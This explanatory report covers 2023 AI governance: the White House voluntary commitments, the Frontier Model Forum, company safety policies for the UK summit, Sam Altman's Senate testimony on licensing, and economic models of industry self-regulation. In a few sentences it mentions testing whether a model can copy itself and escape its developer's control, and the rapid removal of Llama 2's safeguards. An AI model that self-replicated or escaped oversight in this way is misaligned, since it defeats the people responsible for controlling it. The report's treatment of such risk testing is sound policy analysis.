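# Why frontier AI companies welcomed voluntary commitments and called for regulation in 2023

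## What did AI companies sign and ask for in 2023?

In 2023 the companies that built the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems took several steps that no law required and that large technology companies had rarely taken. In May the head of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, asked the United States Senate to consider licensing his industry. In July seven companies signed safety pledges at the White House, and within a week four of them founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In October six companies published their safety policies at the request of the British government.

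People in Washington contrasted the AI companies with the social media companies of the decade before. Bruce Reed, the White House official in charge of AI policy, said the tech industry had "made a mistake in warding off any kind of oversight" back then (Diamond 2023, *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*). Senator Richard Blumenthal told reporters after the May hearing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "night and day compared to other CEOs" (Understanding AI, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*). The companies' motives are still disputed.

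### Frontier models and their makers

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions, whereas older systems mostly did one job each. In mid-2023 the best-known frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-4, and its rivals included Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Training produces a model's weights, a file of billions or trillions of numbers that determine what the model can do.

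Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, Tim Fist wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Fist thought the seven companies at the White House in July included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to do it. OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train such models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023).

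In 2023 there was no agreed definition of a frontier model. The British government's definition, quoted by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright in *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), covered models that "match or exceed" the best of the day, and so included GPT-4. The four founders of the industry body used a narrower definition in their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), which required a frontier model to exceed the most advanced existing models. They also limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy such models. On a literal reading, no organisation qualified at launch, including the founders, though they presumably had their next models in mind.

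### From the pause letter to the UK summit

| Date in 2023 | Event | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models | Future of Life Institute and outside signers |
| 4 May | White House meeting on the risks of AI | Heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| 16 May | Senate hearing at which Altman proposes licensing | OpenAI, IBM and the scientist Gary Marcus |
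| 21 July | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 26 July | Launch of the Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September | Second group signs the commitments | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 27 October | Company safety policies appear, ahead of the UK AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |

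The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the March letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the letter a week after its date, and the number of signatures later passed 31,000. The signers also asked for new regulators, liability for harm, outside auditing and watermarks on synthetic content. The July pledges include milder versions of the auditing and watermarking proposals, but not the pause or liability.

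Six weeks later Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives. The White House (2023) listed three topics in its readout of the meeting: openness about AI systems, ways of evaluating them, and security against attackers. The July pledges deal with all three, since the two sides drafted them in the time between. Diamond described a back-and-forth of several months that began with the May meeting and included some advice from experts outside the industry. Because the text was negotiated, a weak clause might reflect what the companies would not accept, or what the government did not think to ask for. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suspected the former in an interview for Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023).

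At the Senate hearing in between, Altman suggested licensing and testing models above some threshold of capability. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, according to the transcript Hendrix (2023) published as *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*.

Eight more companies signed in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). White House officials called the pledges a "bridge to government action", and an executive order was already in preparation. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

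The British government asked companies to set out their policies in nine areas, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Seven companies received the request, according to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Six answered on 27 October, and The Independent's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* does not list Inflection among them. The government published 42 recommended practices the same day, and a rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues found that the leading companies fell short of them. At the AI Safety Summit, the companies, including Inflection, agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *AI safety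 risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*.

### How a voluntary commitment differs from a law

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government, with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. Diamond reported that White House officials admitted the July pledges had no enforcement mechanism. Wang and colleagues point out that the pledges also included no way to monitor what the companies did.

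The promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of its founding statute, and it has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned of this risk in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. The FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI that same July, so enforcement was a realistic possibility. But someone has to show that a company broke its promise, and loose wording makes that hard. When Wang and colleagues tried to score the companies, they found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own.

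Unlike a voluntary commitment, a licensing law would apply to developers whether or not they consented. They would need a government permit to build or release certain models, and the government could withdraw it.

### The eight White House commitments

The White House published the pledges in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), grouped under safety, security and trust. Officials conceded at the time that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised. The pledges vary a good deal in how much they added to existing practice.

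In the first pledge, the companies promised that their own staff and outside experts would red-team new models, meaning attack them to find out what harm someone could do with them. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, social harms such as bias, and a model's ability to use tools, control physical systems and copy itself. Most of the seven already red-teamed their models internally, but Diamond says a joint promise to let outsiders test before release was new.

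Even the outside testing was familiar to OpenAI. In its policy for the UK summit, OpenAI wrote that external testers had examined GPT-4 before its release for weapons, hacking, tool use and self-replication, which nearly matches the White House list. The company wrote this after signing and may have borrowed the wording, but Altman had already told the Senate in May about external red-teaming of GPT-4. None of the companies promised to use any particular test, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). They also did not promise any particular response to a bad result. Ee and O'Brien remark in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text does not formally link a red team's findings to the decision to release.

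In the second pledge, the companies promised to share information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing so. Four of them set one up five days later, the quickest visible result of any of the pledges. The pledge may also have benefited the signers. Ee and O'Brien mentioned a worry among researchers that antitrust law could stop rivals from cooperating on safety, and thought the White House's endorsement might ease that worry.

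The third pledge was to treat unreleased model weights as "core intellectual property" and protect them from hackers and disloyal staff. The weights were the companies' most valuable asset, and Fist observed in the CNAS commentary that they had a financial reason to protect them anyway. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and found nothing to credit for this pledge for 11 of the 16 signatories. That is weak evidence of neglect, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about their security.

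The accompanying fact sheet allowed companies to release model weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", wording that Paul Scharre of CNAS called a "gaping hole". Meta could therefore sign without changing its release policy. Days before the signing, it had released Llama 2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and a version without its safeguards was online within a day.

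In the fourth pledge, the companies agreed to pay outsiders bounties or prizes for reporting unsafe behaviour in their AI systems, or to add those systems to their existing bug bounty programmes. This was a modest extension for companies that already had such programmes.

Fifth, the companies promised to develop systems for watermarking AI-generated sound and images or otherwise marking their origin, along with tools for checking whether content came from a particular company's model. The pledge did not cover text, although the most powerful systems of the day mainly produced text. Caleb Withers of CNAS thought this was a missed opportunity, though he acknowledged that people can defeat a text watermark by paraphrasing.

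In the sixth pledge, the companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limits, safety evaluations and effects on society. Several companies already published some of this and held back the rest, citing competition and safety. The law firm Slaughter and May doubted, in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, that the pledge would make them publish more than they wanted to. The companies also promised to disclose evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as they judged it responsible to do so.

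The last two pledges are the loosest. In the seventh, the companies "commit generally" to researching bias and privacy, protecting children, and empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Tech Brew that companies had been cutting those teams in the preceding months. In the eighth, they promise to build frontier AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and to support education about AI. This pledge didn't restrict the companies, and they had commercial reasons to do much of what it promised.

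### Which models the pledges covered, and for how long

The scope clause at the top of the text matters more than most of the pledges under it. Where a pledge mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning "more powerful than any currently released models", which included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. Those pledges therefore covered no product on sale on 21 July. As Fist noted, they also would not have covered a new model that was only as good as GPT-4.

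The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments cover every later model better than GPT-4, whoever makes it. If the frontier moves with each release, the second company to reach a given level has no obligations for that model. OpenAI, at least, treated DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, as within its commitments.

The drafters changed the test for which models were covered when a second group of companies signed in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the best one "produced by the company making the commitment". Without that change, a company well behind GPT-4 could have signed and committed to very little. The September text is softer in other places, because signers had to consider the listed risks only where relevant to a model's capabilities and use, and would share information only in ways consistent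 with their contracts.

In the second clause, the companies said they intended the pledges to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This could mean that they expected a law and meant to fill the gap until it came, or that they were offering to do without one. The White House took the first view, and wrote in its preamble to *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* that the pledges were "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In the list itself, the companies said only that their promises were "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime".

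OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, issued when the company signed, similarly said that the pledges would contribute concrete practices to governments' discussions of new laws. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the pledges would help bring about regulation or block it. The wait for regulation proved longer than the word "bridge" suggested. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, which his successor rescinded, but nobody revoked the pledges. OpenAI argued in a later policy statement that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments", and asked for mandatory national rules.

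### Signing a pledge and asking for a law

Signing a pledge and asking for a law are different acts, and a motive that explains one may not explain the other. A company that signs a pledge accepts a burden its competitors can decline, but it keeps a good deal of control because it interprets the wording itself and can withdraw with some embarrassment. A company that asks for a law is requesting a rule that will also bind its competitors and that it cannot withdraw from. But asking places almost no burden on the company until a legislature starts writing the rule, and the company can still fight over the details then.

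Signing voluntary commitments and calling for regulation did not always go together. OpenAI did both. IBM argued in May against regulating the technology itself but signed the pledges in September. Meta signed in July but was not at the May meeting and did not help found the Forum. These differences make it risky to generalize about the companies' motives.

Some observers immediately suspected the companies' motives. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR (2023) that big established firms like arrangements of this kind because they can shape them to their own benefit while newcomers have no say. His argument is close to what economists call raising rivals' costs, in which a firm gains from a rule that costs it money because the rule costs its competitors more. Nonnecke suspected that the companies wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded". James Steyer of Common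 Sense Media, a child safety group, expected lip service. Others suspected pre-emption by self-regulation, in which an industry restrains itself a little so that people stop pressing for a stricter law.

Other explanations are more charitable. The March letter had described the laboratories as caught in an "out-of-control race", and a company in such a race might welcome a rule that slowed everyone. The executives might also have meant what they said about the dangers. A company can have several of these motives at once, but we would expect them to produce different behaviour.

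| Proposed motive | Act it fits best | What one would expect to observe if it were the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Heading off stricter law | Pledging | Companies sign when a strict law looks likely, then cite the pledges as a reason not to pass it |
| Raising rivals' costs | Asking for law | Companies favour rules that weigh most on smaller or open-weight developers, and resist exemptions for them |
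| Shaping definitions and gaining clear rules | Both | Companies spend their effort on thresholds, tests and standards, and propose ones that match what they already do |
| Reputation and sales | Pledging | Companies publicise their promises to customers and do least where nobody can check |
| Restraining a race | Both, if the main rivals are included | Companies tie their own restraint to that of rivals, and want someone to verify it |
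| Sincere concern about risk | Both | Executives gave the same warnings before there was anything to gain, and back binding rules that would cost their own company money or time |

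## What did Sam Altman ask the Senate for?

Altman's request to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May was the best-known call for regulation in 2023, and he made it in several versions. In writing, he asked the government to "consider" licensing. Under questioning the same morning, he said he would create a federal agency that could revoke a developer's licence. In his June answers to follow-up questions, he still supported licensing but did not mention the agency.

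### The written statement

Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) mostly describes OpenAI's products and safety work. Near the end, he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives to comply. Registration is usually much weaker than licensing, because a registered developer only has to tell the government what it is building. Congress could therefore have followed his advice by requiring only registration, without giving anyone the power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

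He also suggested that the government bring together a range of experts and organisations to write safety standards and update them regularly. He wanted policymakers to consider global licensing, perhaps overseen by an intergovernmental body. He did not say what the threshold should be, who would issue the licences or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

One sentence in Altman's submission points towards the July pledges. Less than two weeks after the White House meeting of 4 May, he wrote that OpenAI looked forward to working with the administration "to announce meaningful steps" against the risks of AI.

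### The plan he gave Senator Kennedy

Altman's opening remarks were about as cautious as his written ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript, shows that others brought up the new agency first. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI, told Senator Dick Durbin that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI. Senator Lindsey Graham then compared AI to nuclear power, where a commission licenses each plant, and asked Altman whether he wanted something similar. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for licences and would be "enthusiastic" about an agency. Graham asked whether the agency should be able to withdraw a licence, so that a company could be "taken out of business". Altman said it clearly should.

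Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. He told them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that Congress might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone. Altman's answer had three parts:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could revoke the licence and make sure that developers complied with safety standards.
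2. The standards would include specific tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. Altman's example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
3. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards, so that the verdict would not rest only with the company or the agency.

The third part may have gone beyond what OpenAI was doing at the time. Altman told the senators in his opening remarks that the company already engaged outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing new systems. His written statement was more modest. It said that the experts gave feedback and that one outside group, the Alignment Research Center, carried out a "preliminary" evaluation of GPT-4's ability to act autonomously. Marcus disputed the claim about audits in his written testimony, which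 appears with a rush transcript in dig.watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). He wrote that OpenAI had said it was important to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, but to his knowledge had not yet done so.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power used in training, though the government would have to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do. He asked to send a considered answer later, but when Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named a model that could help create new biological agents and a model that could "persuade, manipulate, influence" what people do or believe.

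The second example is hard to reconcile with what he told Senator Mazie Hirono a few minutes earlier. She could not imagine a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI, and Altman assured her that he did not mean today's models. He wanted licensing as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. But he had also told Senator Josh Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. If persuasion was the test, GPT-4 might already have needed a licence, depending on how much persuasion counted. Altman was improvising, so the slip, if it was one, is probably better evidence that the proposal was unfinished than of what he wanted from it.

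### What the senators asked about his reasons

Durbin called the hearing historic and said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He and Graham both asked why companies would want regulation, and the two companies at the hearing gave different answers.

Graham asked Altman why he was so willing to have an agency. Altman answered that OpenAI had been equally clear about the benefits and downsides of its technology, "and so that's why we think we need an agency". Durbin put his question to Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, who talked more about customers and the public than about danger. She said that trust was IBM's "license to operate" and that the company had been calling for AI regulation for years.

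Kennedy also asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. "You need a lawyer or an agent," Kennedy told him, and Altman replied that he did the job because he loved it. Without equity, Altman would not get richer when OpenAI's share price rose, though he could want the company to win for other reasons. OpenAI itself still had financial incentives. It had just taken a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and although it capped its investors' profits, it needed revenue and more capital to build larger models.

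Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said that American industry might slow down so much that China or another country overtook it, and that regulation might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He remarked that regulation had clearly gone that way before. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said, and on Google and the few others in the lead, while start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects should have room to work. He said they would still have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model could also do great harm.

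Altman had described regulatory capture, or at least one common form of it, without using the term. Marcus, who spoke next, used it. He said he agreed with everything Altman had said, and warned of rules that would resemble greenwashing, where "nothing really happens" except that the burden keeps small companies out. The best-known objection to Altman's proposal was therefore in the hearing record, partly in his own words. This counts somewhat in Altman's favour, because it gave senators a standard to hold him to. But it was easy to say, and a company that hoped to burden its rivals would also have had good reason to say it. Whether a licence could spare smaller competitors depends on its threshold, which Altman had left open.

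Hawley doubted that an agency would work. According to the dig.watch transcript, he said that for a hundred years federal agencies had usually ended up under the control of the industries they regulate. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies, and asked Altman what was wrong with that. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue. He then agreed that clearer consumer protection laws would be good, but didn't take up Hawley's idea of a new right to sue.

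Senator Cory Booker worried that a handful of corporations would dominate AI. Altman thought that only a small number of companies would ever be able to afford to train the most advanced models, and he saw some benefit in the government having fewer developers to watch. He thought AI was democratic in that many businesses were building products on OpenAI's models. The licence he described for training powerful models would not have applied to these businesses, which were OpenAI's customers, so sparing small companies was good for OpenAI's sales as well as for competition.

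Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had heard other industries say they favoured rules, "but not those rules". He told the witnesses at the end of the session that he sensed a genuine willingness to take part. Earlier, he had warned them that the companies' scientists would "run circles" around an agency without money and scientific expertise.

### How IBM and Gary Marcus differed from Altman

| Question at the hearing | Altman (OpenAI) | Montgomery (IBM) | Marcus |
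|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new federal agency? | Yes | "I don't think so", later more open to it | Yes, at cabinet level |
| Require a licence? | Yes, above a threshold of capability | For some tools, potentially | Yes, once the developer shows that benefits outweigh harms |
| Where should the strictest rules apply? | The most capable future models | High-risk uses, such as credit and hiring | Systems released to a very large public |
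| Pause training for six months? | No | No | Would rather hold back mass release |

IBM called its approach "precision regulation". In her written testimony, Montgomery compared AI to a wrench, which can be used to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane. The rules for desks and aeroplanes depend on their use, she argued, and the rules for AI should too. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face few requirements, while a company that used AI to decide on loans or jobs would have to assess its effects and test it for bias. She said regulating the technology itself would be "a serious error". She wanted existing regulators to oversee AI, partly because she feared that creating a new agency would delay action on present harms, but she agreed with Senator Chris Coons that those regulators lacked money and legal powers. When Booker asked whether she could imagine also needing a specialised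 agency, she said "absolutely", so her opposition to a new agency was softer than her exchange with Graham suggested.

Montgomery's plan would have covered products already on the market, which Altman's licence mostly would not. She also wanted developers to disclose technical information about their models and the data used to train them. IBM already gave its clients fact sheets of this kind. OpenAI had not told the public what it trained GPT-4 on, as Marcus complained at the hearing, so disclosure would have required a bigger change from OpenAI than from IBM. Each company proposed strict rules that suited its own business fairly well. IBM sold AI tools to other businesses, and Montgomery wrote that customers would "vote with their wallets" if companies behaved irresponsibly.

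Marcus had no such product to protect, although he had founded AI companies. He shared Altman's wish for an agency and wanted it to review systems before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, monitor them afterwards and recall them if necessary. But he did not trust the companies to be the only ones helping to design it, and wrote that "we have to stop letting them set all the rules". He said their preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us'" and asked why anyone should, given the money at stake. He pointed out that OpenAI had begun with a promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and, seven years later, was largely beholden to Microsoft. He wanted independent scientists to have access to systems before release.

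Marcus had signed the March letter asking for a six-month pause in training, but even he did not defend the pause as a practical plan. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start within six months. He saw no point in a fixed-length pause and wanted audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. This was a broader demand than the one he had made to Kennedy, which was for tests before release.

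### Governance of superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

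They proposed an international authority for systems like these, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would supervise any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed them. Tracking the use of computing power and energy would help it find these projects. Companies could start by voluntarily doing some of what the authority might later require, and individual countries could follow with their own laws. Voluntary commitments would then be a first step towards regulation, which is also how the White House described the pledges two months later.

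Altman had already mentioned the IAEA to Durbin, and admitted that the idea sounded naive. He thought it could work because few companies made the necessary chips and the United States had power over them. The post also suggested an idea he did not raise with the senators, that the leading developers might agree, backed by a new organisation, to limit how fast the capabilities of frontier models grew each year. Such a limit would have held OpenAI back considerably, since it was in the lead and wanted to build larger models. But it would also have slowed the companies trying to catch up, which makes the suggestion weaker evidence that OpenAI was willing to act against its own interests.

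The post says companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below the capability threshold without licences or audits, which it calls burdensome. It describes the risks of existing systems as about the same as those of other internet technologies, and says strict rules for these systems should not distract from the more powerful ones to come. The international body would deal with threats to human existence and leave each country to decide what an AI may say.

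### The answers for the record

After a hearing, senators can send witnesses written questions, and Altman answered his on 22 June. Altman's *Questions for the Record* (2023) is probably the best guide to what OpenAI wanted as a company, because the company had time to choose its words. Kennedy asked what Congress should consider in writing a law, Durbin asked which regulations Altman supported, and Altman answered both with identical paragraphs.

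In them, OpenAI supports "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) OpenAI compares AI licensing with licensing in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It says a licence might require risk assessments before release and up-to-date security and safeguards. It also identifies two unsolved problems, defining the models and avoiding burdens on smaller firms.

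In the company's considered answer to Durbin, Altman did not mention the new agency, although the question was open enough to invite it. He left out the requirement for independent audits too, mentioning only assessments that licence holders would perform. These were the two parts of the Kennedy plan that would have let outsiders overrule OpenAI. Altman did not withdraw either idea, and nobody asked him directly whether he still held them. He also now saw a role for voluntary commitments by companies, even before new laws took effect, on testing before release, marking the origin of content, and trust and safety. All three were in the White House pledges a month later.

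Kennedy also followed up on Altman's offer at the hearing to send his office a long list of dangerous capabilities to check for. He asked for the list and for the specific tests that a model had to pass before release. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, a report on the model's risks that OpenAI had published in March, and described the company's procedure. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of requests of a certain kind that a model must refuse, and sometimes judged more broadly whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" on a reasonably stable point.

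Altman's account was candid, but it did not list tests with pass marks. He wrote that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were still working on standard evaluations for dangerous capabilities. A licensing agency set up in 2023 would therefore have had no agreed test to apply and would probably have relied on those companies to create one.

### Which OpenAI products would the proposals have touched?

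In May 2023 OpenAI's main products were ChatGPT, the language models behind it, DALL-E 2 and the speech recognition system Whisper. The language models included GPT-4, which customers could also build into their own software. With the possible exception of GPT-4, which might have met the persuasion threshold, none of these products would have needed a licence under the plan Altman explained to Hirono. The same is true under the June answers, which apply to models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". The first OpenAI model that clearly needed a licence would have been GPT-4's successor.

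Some of the smaller rules Altman endorsed would have applied to OpenAI's existing products. He said labeling AI-generated images would be "a great policy", and that rule would have covered DALL-E 2. He liked Blumenthal's idea of independent scorecards for accuracy, which would have applied to ChatGPT. He also told Ossoff that users should be able to delete their data and keep it out of training, both of which ChatGPT already allowed.

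Altman was more guarded about rules that could have immediately cost OpenAI a lot. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to promise not to train on copyrighted songs without the artists' consent. He did not promise this, but said that creators should benefit from the technology and that OpenAI was still talking to them about how. In June he wrote that OpenAI did not believe public policy should restrict "anyone's ability to learn from a work". On liability, he conceded at the hearing that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In his written answer in June, he asked for responsibility to be shared with users and with companies that build on AI services, and warned that overly strict liability could lead to heavy censorship of what AI systems offer.

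Altman was thus more definite about rules for models that OpenAI had yet to build than about rules for the products it was selling. This is consistent with wanting credit for supporting regulation without soon having to comply with it, but also with believing that GPT-4 was fairly safe and that its successors might not be.

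## Were the pledges meant to head off stricter law?

In 1995 six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they wanted to head off legal restrictions. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; final version 2000) opens by quoting that report, then uses an economic model to work out when pre-empting regulation in this way benefits firms. The paper is mainly about pollution, but its reasoning is general enough to try applying to the White House commitments.

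### How a small pledge can stop a campaign

Pressing for a law takes a lot of effort, because people have to learn how a danger affects them, work out which rule would help and find others to lobby with. If companies already do part of what a law would require, the law would add less, and at some point it would add too little to be worth a campaign.

Suppose, for example, that an AI safety law would bring 10 units of safety, each worth 1 to the public, and that campaigning for it would cost the public 4. Without a pledge, the public campaigns because the law is worth more than the campaign costs. If the companies pledge 6 units, the law would add only 4 more, just enough to cover the campaign. Nobody campaigns, and the companies avoid having to provide the other 4 units.

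| Cost of organising (invented) | Smallest pledge that stops the campaign | Units the companies avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 10 |

The harder it is to organise a campaign for a law, the less the companies have to offer to head it off. If organising costs 10 or more, nobody would campaign even without an offer, so companies that only wanted to avoid a law would offer nothing.

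In the full model, the companies move first and choose how far to restrain themselves. The public sees this and decides whether to organise. If it does, both sides lobby, and the government adds a mandatory requirement that depends on how much each side spends. To keep the public from organising, the companies look for the smallest pledge V that leaves it no better off if it organises. At that pledge, U(V) = W(V) − f, where U(V) is how well off the public is if it accepts the pledge, W(V) is how well off it would be after lobbying, minus what it spent on lobbying, and f is the fixed cost of getting organised. In the example, U(V) is 6, W(V) is 10 and f is 4.

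If a campaign is very easy to organise, a pledge big enough to prevent it may cost the companies more than fighting the law, in which case they stop pledging. So the theory predicts the most generous pledges when a law is a serious threat but not yet certain.

Companies can also head off a law more easily together, because each would rather let its competitors adopt the voluntary measures and still benefit from the absence of a law. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that antitrust authorities should generally let an industry agree on such measures. In 2023 the White House coordinated the companies' commitments.

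Maxwell and colleagues found that pre-emption can leave both the public and the companies better off than a law would. After a pledge, people have less left to ask for, so they spend less on lobbying. The companies lobby harder, because each further unit costs them more. The government then requires less than it would have without a pledge, but the reduction is smaller than the pledge, so the total goes up. This gives the public a better fallback, which the companies have to match to prevent a law. In the invented example, if a fight after a pledge would end with 11 units, the companies must pledge 7, because the public would have 7 left after spending 4 on lobbying to win 11.

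This result depends on some conditions. Lobbying by one side must not greatly change how well the other side's lobbying works. A unit of restraint must cost the same whether a company volunteers it or a government requires it. The pledge must also be binding. Maxwell and colleagues suggested that a company could build the pledge into its equipment, or advertise it so heavily that the company could not back out. "Better off" means only better off than after a political fight, which in their model produces too little regulation because the public is large and each person leaves the lobbying to others.

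The White House commitments were not binding in this sense. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories on how well they kept them, based on what the companies had disclosed. The average was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. A pledge is less likely to stop people from asking for a law if they doubt that companies will keep it. If the public expected companies to deliver only half of a 6-unit pledge, it would count the pledge as 3 units. The law would then be worth another 7 units, so a campaign costing 4 would go ahead.

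### The evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on American factories. From 1987, a federal law required factories to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the figures. Campaigners could now easily find out who was polluting, which should have made regulation a greater threat and companies more willing to cut pollution voluntarily. Releases of 17 chemicals that the government did not regulate at the time fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992.

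The researchers then compared states, measuring the threat of regulation by the share of residents who belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two environmental groups. States with more members had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, even after the researchers allowed for the effect of pollution on membership. Over the period, the dirtier states other than Montana caught up with the cleaner ones. The researchers thought campaigners in Montana might still find it too hard to organise to be a threat.

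Companies may also have cut their releases because they were worried about investors, even with no law in prospect. On the day the figures first came out, share prices fell for companies that reported releases, and the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their releases more than others in their industry. There are also no figures from before 1987 for comparison. At most, the state data show that companies restrain themselves more when the threat of law is greater, but they don't show that this restraint prevented any laws.

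### Do pledges make people stop asking for laws?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested the other half of the theory in experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. The questions covered six issues, including overfishing of bluefin tuna, plastic packaging, genetically modified food and car fuel efficiency.

In the question about cars, people said whether the government should require every new car to reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020. They then answered again, assuming that all car companies had voluntarily promised 50 miles per gallon or, in another version, 40. In a further scenario, only half of the companies had made the promise. Malhotra and colleagues wrote in their supporting information that they chose 40 because it was close to what existing rules required on average. The weaker promise is therefore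 a fair stand-in for a company's pledge to do roughly what it already does.

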